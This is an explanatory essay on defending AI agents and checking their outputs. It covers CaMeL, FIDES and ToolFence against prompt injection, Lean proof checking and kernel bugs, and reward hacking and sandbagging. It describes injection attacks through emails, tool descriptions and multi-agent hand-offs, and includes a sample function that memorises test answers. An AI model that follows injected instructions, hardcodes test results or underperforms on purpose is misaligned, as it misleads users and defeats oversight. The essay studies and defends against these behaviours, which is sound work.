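The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. One kind squares a number repeatedly and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. Take N = 77, which is 7 × 11, and square 2 ten times:

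2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes, 7 and 11, can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so they only need to calculate 2^4 = 16. As far as anyone knows, people without the primes have to do the squarings one after another, and a real puzzle can require billions.

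An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a long time to solve, then disguises the puzzle as the random variation found in ordinary prompts. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter is much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's weights. It also requires a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but point out that attacks that once looked artificial have later caused real losses. A second theorem covers output filters. For any model, there is a similar model and a definition of harm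 for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful outputs, even one that runs for longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which is right if "safe" means a guarantee for every possible model. Filters may still stop most attacks on a particular model, and a company can use a filter as powerful as the model itself, although it then has to trust the filter. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that restricts what can happen after a model reads an attack, rather than trying to recognise attacks.

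### One email request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a design for agent pipelines that handle untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL extends a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the planning model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a reading model, which has no tools.

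Suppose an editor at the publisher asks: "Find the costs lawyer's address in my last email and send her our summary of the Dunmore judgment." Willison's account follows a similar request, which CaMeL would handle like this:

1. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_reading_model("Find the lawyer's address",
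                            email, format=EmailAddress)
summary = get_file("Dunmore summary")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model searches the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
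5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

The values in this program might have these labels:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| email | Outside sender | The editor |
| address | Outside sender, reading model | The editor |
| summary | Publisher's files | Staff and registered customers |

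Suppose an attacker has put an instruction in the email to forward the editor's whole mailbox. The agent won't follow it, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email, and the program has no such step.

If the email instead gives the attacker's address as the lawyer's, the reading model may well return it. Willison's original design would have sent the summary there. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from an outside sender. Unless the address belongs to one of the publisher's registered customers, a sensible policy for `send_email` refuses it or asks the editor to approve it. The policy would also stop the message if the lawyer's real address were new, so the editor would sometimes have to approve harmless emails.

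### What CaMeL guarantees

If the policies are in force, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add actions to the plan or make a tool call send labelled data anywhere a policy forbids. These guarantees don't depend on a model detecting an attack, but they do assume that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter are trustworthy.

The first guarantee allows one kind of influence, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the program creates a calendar entry when an email asks for a meeting and archives the email otherwise, the sender can decide which of these happens but can't cause a third action.

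Both guarantees apply to a single agent and can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

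The remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates the instructions from the data in each request between agents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. In a test with cooperating agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no policies, so the results measure only the protection of the plan.

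### Completed tasks and successful attacks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in the data. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 67% of the tasks.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared CaMeL with their own design. ToolFence turns the user's request into a list of permissions, such as one payment of £100 to the account named in a particular bill. Ordinary software then checks each tool call, including its recipient and amount, against the list. If a necessary permission is missing, a separate model decides whether to grant it. The results on AgentDojo were as follows:

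| Model | Protection | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | None | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-max | CaMeL | 43.1% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-max | ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 37.1% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ToolFence | 57.5% | 55.2% | 0.0% |

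In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced task completion by more than 20 percentage points. On a sample of tasks, it took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor, so they had less reason to make CaMeL perform well. Ma and colleagues, who tested both kinds of defence, also found CaMeL the most effective overall, and it reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

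Much of this loss occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format. The loss is smaller with better models. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

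AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly simple. Li and colleagues used another benchmark, in which attackers spread their instructions over several records the agent reads during a long task. With Qwen3-max, these attacks succeeded 76.3% of the time without protection, 35.2% with CaMeL and 29.4% with ToolFence. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover false values inside planned steps, which may account for some of the remaining successes.

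### FIDES and other successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but plans one step at a time. The planning model can see trusted results as they arrive. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading.

When data is combined, the result is labelled untrusted if any of the inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. Two basic policies rely on these labels. A tool call with serious consequences can go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data can be sent only to people who may read it.

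FIDES can also show the planning model a very small amount of untrusted information. Suppose the editor asks the agent to create a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The reading model answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it. The label records that the value is a yes-or-no answer, so a policy can accept it while rejecting free text from the same emails.

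Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without this yes-or-no feature. They counted successful attacks after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
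| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped all the attacks, with or without the variables. The variables let the agent complete more tasks under those policies in every area except travel. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Many banking tasks failed by design because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

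FIDES guarantees only that data don't flow directly to the wrong place. An outsider who can watch which tools the agent uses may still infer something about private data. In an example from Tallam and Miller that also affects CaMeL, a program contacts a website as many times as some secret number, so the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

Microsoft announced the release of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a developer toolkit, in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). It has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Google Cloud's platform for company agents uses a related design, which checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted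 in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Applying those rules presumably takes a model's judgement, so this check can't give the same kind of guarantee as a policy written in code. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, to verify CaMeL's plans before they run.

### False content, bad policies and tired users

An attacker who can't change the plan can still corrupt the data it handles. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reading model to return an empty summary. At the publisher, a litigant could hide a sentence in a document to make the reading model record a dismissed appeal as allowed. The program would store the record in the correct database field, and no policy about sources or readers would stop it unless the publisher refused all summaries of outside documents. To catch the error, the publisher would have to compare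 the outcome with the court's list of decisions or have an editor check it.

A false summary can also mislead a person. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary could repeat an instruction from the document, such as a request to forward a file, and the editor might follow it.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the publisher's policy lets anyone in the address book receive any file, and the agent automatically adds new correspondents to the address book, an attacker can get into the address book with one email and ask for a file with a second. A strict policy interrupts people constantly, and an editor who approves forty harmless recipients a day will probably approve a harmful one too. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, and Willison recalls that even the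 security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged.

Finally, the planning model can make mistakes even when there is no attacker. If the editor asks for the summary of the Dunmore judgment to go to "the lawyer" and the planning model picks the opposing side's lawyer from the list of registered customers, all the labels are trusted and the policy allows the email. The user can also introduce an attack by accident, because CaMeL trusts the whole request. If an editor pastes a paragraph from an unfamiliar website into the request, the planning model receives any malicious instructions in that paragraph.

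### Signed tool descriptions and signed prompts

CaMeL's planning model also reads tool descriptions, which attackers can write. An attacker might describe a tool as a currency converter, then add that the agent should first send it the user's files. Li and colleagues tested attacks of this kind with Qwen3-max. The attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time without protection, 12.3% with CaMeL and 6.1% with ToolFence.

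As with model files, a signature on the description protects against tampering in transit but not against a dishonest maker. The maker could give the publisher's engineers a harmless description to approve, then sign a different one a month later. To prevent that, the publisher should record the hash of the approved description and have the agent reject any other. The engineers still have to recognise a harmful description when they first read it.

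The publisher could sign prompts in the same way. Its server might sign the agent's standing instructions, and a director might sign a request to release a payment. The interpreter would check each signature before passing the text to the planning model, so an intruder couldn't change the request on the way unnoticed. Ordinary software has to do this check, because a language model can't be relied on to verify a signature, and an email can claim to carry the director's signature when it doesn't. If the program then joins the signed request and an unsigned email into one input, the model can't reliably tell them apart.

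A valid signature on a document doesn't make every instruction in it safe to follow. Suppose a court signs a judgment that quotes a litigant's letter in full, and the letter contains an instruction to AI systems. The signature is valid and the court did issue those words, but it didn't intend anyone to act on them. The court also has no authority over the publisher's email or bank account.

Signatures are still useful for assigning labels. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a system could label the address as trusted and the body of the email as untrusted. The publisher could likewise use the court's signature to confirm where a judgment came from, while the publisher's policies prevent any text in the judgment from authorising a payment or an email.

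## Outputs checked by tests and by proof assistants

Proofs are the best case for checking a model's output, because mathematicians can specify a theorem exactly. No program can check whether the legal publisher's summaries are faithful, since nobody can specify exactly what makes a summary faithful. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. The check works even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable or dishonest, and the person running it doesn't need to know which model that was.

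### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem step (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that B is true, given a proof `h` that A implies B and a proof `a` of A. The part after `:=` is the proof, which applies `h` to `a`. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision, confirms that `h` turns a proof of A into a proof of B and that `a` is a proof of A. If a model wrote just `a` after the `:=`, the kernel would reject it, because `a` proves A, not B. A long proof combines many steps of this kind.

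Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a machine-checked proof to a certificate in cryptography. An untrusted process can search for the proof by any method, and a small trusted program then checks it. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true regardless of who or what wrote the proof, whereas a zero-knowledge proof shows that a certain model produced an answer, which may be wrong.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An internal AI model had written it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof file, so the result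 didn't depend on trusting any one machine. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao expected that mathematicians would still need some time to work out how the argument goes.

### Blow-up with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

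∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof in September that blow-up can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started work, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved that blow-up can happen with no outside force, and also supplied a Lean version.

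A newspaper could report both results under the headline "AI proves that fluid equations blow up". In a much simplified notation, the two theorems are:

```
with force:     ∃ u₀ f, Smooth u₀ ∧ Smooth f ∧ BlowsUp u₀ f
without force:  ∃ u₀,   Smooth u₀ ∧ BlowsUp u₀ 0
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and u₀ is the initial velocity. The second line implies the first because zero counts as a smooth force, but the reverse doesn't hold. After September it was still possible that a fluid with no force on it never blows up.

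The README of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, which contains the Lean code, gives two versions of the September theorem, with details that a headline would omit. The theorem rules out smooth solutions whose energy stays bounded for a fluid that fills all of space, and all smooth solutions for a fluid that repeats periodically. Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these statements, so someone has to read the code to check which one it proves.

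### When the statement is wrong

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that it can't establish whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
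```

The symbol ∀ means "for all". The line looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will manage to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy does more damage:

```
∃ n : ℕ, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This requires only that some exponent works, and n = 0 does, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might think it proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

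Errors are harder to spot when a statement relies on long definitions. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because experts had already added its statement to Mathlib and vetted it.

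The Lean code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 had theorems with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main result, but anyone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

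Lean's comparator tool makes such a mismatch much harder to miss:

1. Someone the customer trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and a placeholder where the proof should go.
2. The tool compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the proof in a format that can't run code.
4. It checks that the submitted theorem matches the challenge exactly, including every definition the statement uses.
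5. It has several kernels check the exported proof.

The sandbox is needed because compiling a Lean project can run its author's code, as opening a pickle file can. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends this procedure for them. The person who writes the challenge file can still state the theorem incorrectly.

### Axioms, kernels and a false disproof

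Every proof starts from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. A project can declare more, and a model that adds the axiom 0 = 1 can then prove anything. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether a placeholder stands in for a missing proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports that Alpöge's main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind the proof with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte. This integrity check matters because an altered definition of a prime number or of the zeta function would have changed what the theorem means.

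The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, both wrongly accepted the disproof.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, it dropped some parts from an intermediate version and so never checked them. An invalid term in one of those parts led to a proof of "false", from which anything follows. Nanoda did check those parts, but the version Kumar used had a different bug that made it accept the invalid term. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

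Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compares the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. De Moura replies that the failure required two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. He adds that an OpenAI system then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. This answers Paulson only in part, because researchers went looking for those bugs, and the second checker failed when a false proof actually circulated.

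Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche isn't completely independent of it. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version, con-ron, uses a different programming language and compiler, so a bug would have to affect both versions in the same way to go undetected. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did the official kernel and several checkers from other developers.

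So far, the fear that AI models will exploit such bugs exceeds the evidence for it. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Proof size may become the more pressing problem. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the present method of exporting proofs won't work for the billion-line libraries that some people are proposing.

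### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as both Lean code and a paper. Readers might assume that Lean had checked the paper, but the two contain different arguments in places. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a simple example:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1

They asked a chatbot to translate a "proof" into Lean. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

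They then found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output:

paper: size of output (m derivatives) ≤ C × size of input (m + 4 derivatives)

Lean: size of output (m derivatives) ≤ K × size of input (m + 5 derivatives)

The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about the input, but it is still strong enough for the final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean hasn't checked the paper's version, so a mathematician who wants to reuse that lemma has to verify the version with four derivatives separately. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

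They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The theorem covers every possible ambiguity in any text, so people can still compare one particular paper with its code, but the kernel doesn't do that for them. The legal publisher would face the same difficulty if its model gave reasons for a summary. An editor could confirm from the court's records that the appeal failed, but the model's explanation of why could still be wrong.

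### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can also prove that code is correct, but they mostly run it on a few examples. Suppose the publisher asks a model for a function that reads amounts on German invoices, where "1.260,00" means 1,260 euros, and returns the amount in cents. It supplies two tests:

```
assert parse_cents("1.260,00") == 126000
assert parse_cents("85,50") == 8550
```

The model could return this:

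```
def parse_cents(text):
    known = {"1.260,00": 126000, "85,50": 8550}
    return known.get(text, 0)
```

The function passes both tests and reads every other invoice as zero. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model gets the reward, here a passed test, without doing the task. An honest function would remove the punctuation:

```
def parse_cents(text):
    return int(text.replace(".", "").replace(",", ""))
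```

An unintentional mistake can pass the same tests. If the function removed only the first point, it would read both examples correctly but crash on "1.250.000,00".

A programmer could instead prove a rule that covers every amount. Let write(n) be the German notation for n cents, always with two decimal places:

for every whole number n ≥ 0, parse_cents(write(n)) = n

The function with two memorised answers breaks this rule for almost every input, while the one that actually parses the text satisfies it. But the rule only covers text that `write` produces. If a supplier prints "85" with no decimals, the parsing function reads 85 euros as 85 cents, and the publisher would underpay even though the proof is valid.

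*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from October 2025, measures how often models cheat on tests. It alters coding tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions. In the example above, it might change 8550 in the second test to 8650 and leave the task description alone. A function that follows the description would then fail. A model can pass only by special-casing that amount, editing the test or finding some other way around the task, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. *ImpossibleBench* found that the leading models of the time cheated frequently and that stronger models generally cheated more.

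That result doesn't show how often models cheat when an honest solution exists, and the models tested are no longer the leading ones. But it gives developers a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be more honest about its tests. The publisher can partly protect itself by keeping a few tests secret. A test with one unseen amount would have exposed the function with two memorised answers, but might not have exposed the one that removes only the first point.

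### Passing code from agent to agent

When many agents work together, one agent's accepted output often becomes an example for the next. Sumer Vaid studied the consequences in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the experiment plans in advance, so he couldn't choose afterwards which comparisons to report as the main ones.

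Suppose 20 agents are writing the publisher's invoice software, and each can read the others' accepted code. One agent submits the function with memorised answers, and it passes the tests. The other agents now have a working example of how to pass tests without doing the task.

The publisher might have tested a single agent beforehand and found that it cheats on 1% of tasks. If 20 agents each did one task and chose independently, the chance of at least one cheat would be 18% (1 − 0.99^20), and more than one would be rare. But if seeing an accepted cheat raised the other agents' rate to 50%, one early cheat would lead to nine or ten more. Tests of a single agent can't reveal that difference, so the publisher would have to test a group.

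Rejecting a cheat may not be enough, because an agent that reads the rejected attempt could still learn the cheat from it. A safer design would keep rejected attempts away from other agents, as well as out of the final product. Where possible, the publisher should pass on results without the work that produced them. This is easy with a Lean theorem, because the next agent can use the statement without seeing the proof. It is harder with code, because an agent usually has to read a function to extend it.

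Because agents may copy one another's code, a publisher that catches one agent cheating should first examine the agents that could read that agent's code.

### Work that is worse than it could be

A test shows whether code handled certain examples, but judging whether a model did its best is harder, because a poor result may only mean that the task was difficult. For example, if an AI company suspects that its model does worse work on AI safety research than on other research, the safety research may just be harder.

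The company could test this by giving the model the same coding tasks under two descriptions, one presenting the work as research on making AI safer and the other as research on making it more capable. Suppose the model completes 10% of the tasks under the safety description and 16% under the capability description.

A reviewer could not detect this gap from one piece of work. In this example, the model fails 90% of tasks under the safety description and 84% under the other. A failure is therefore only 1.07 times as likely under the safety description, so a single failure provides almost no evidence. If the tasks were independent, an evaluator would need about 490 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

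The comparison would show that the description changed the results, but not why. Training might have made the model avoid such work, or the wording of one description might have made the task less clear. An open refusal would be easier to deal with, because the company would know it had to get the work done some other way.

Lean would not show whether a model had stopped trying either. If the model returns a proof, Lean's kernel can check it against a complete statement of what it has to establish, regardless of the model's effort. If the model returns nothing after a week, the kernel has nothing to check, and the theorem may be false or too hard, or the model may have stopped trying.

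The publisher could make the same kind of comparison. If it suspected that its model summarised judgments in favour of tobacco companies less accurately than others, it could change the companies' names and products, have the model summarise the original and altered judgments, and ask editors to count the errors without telling them what it was looking for. The publisher would have to think of the right comparison, and the comparison would not detect a model that summarised every judgment equally badly.
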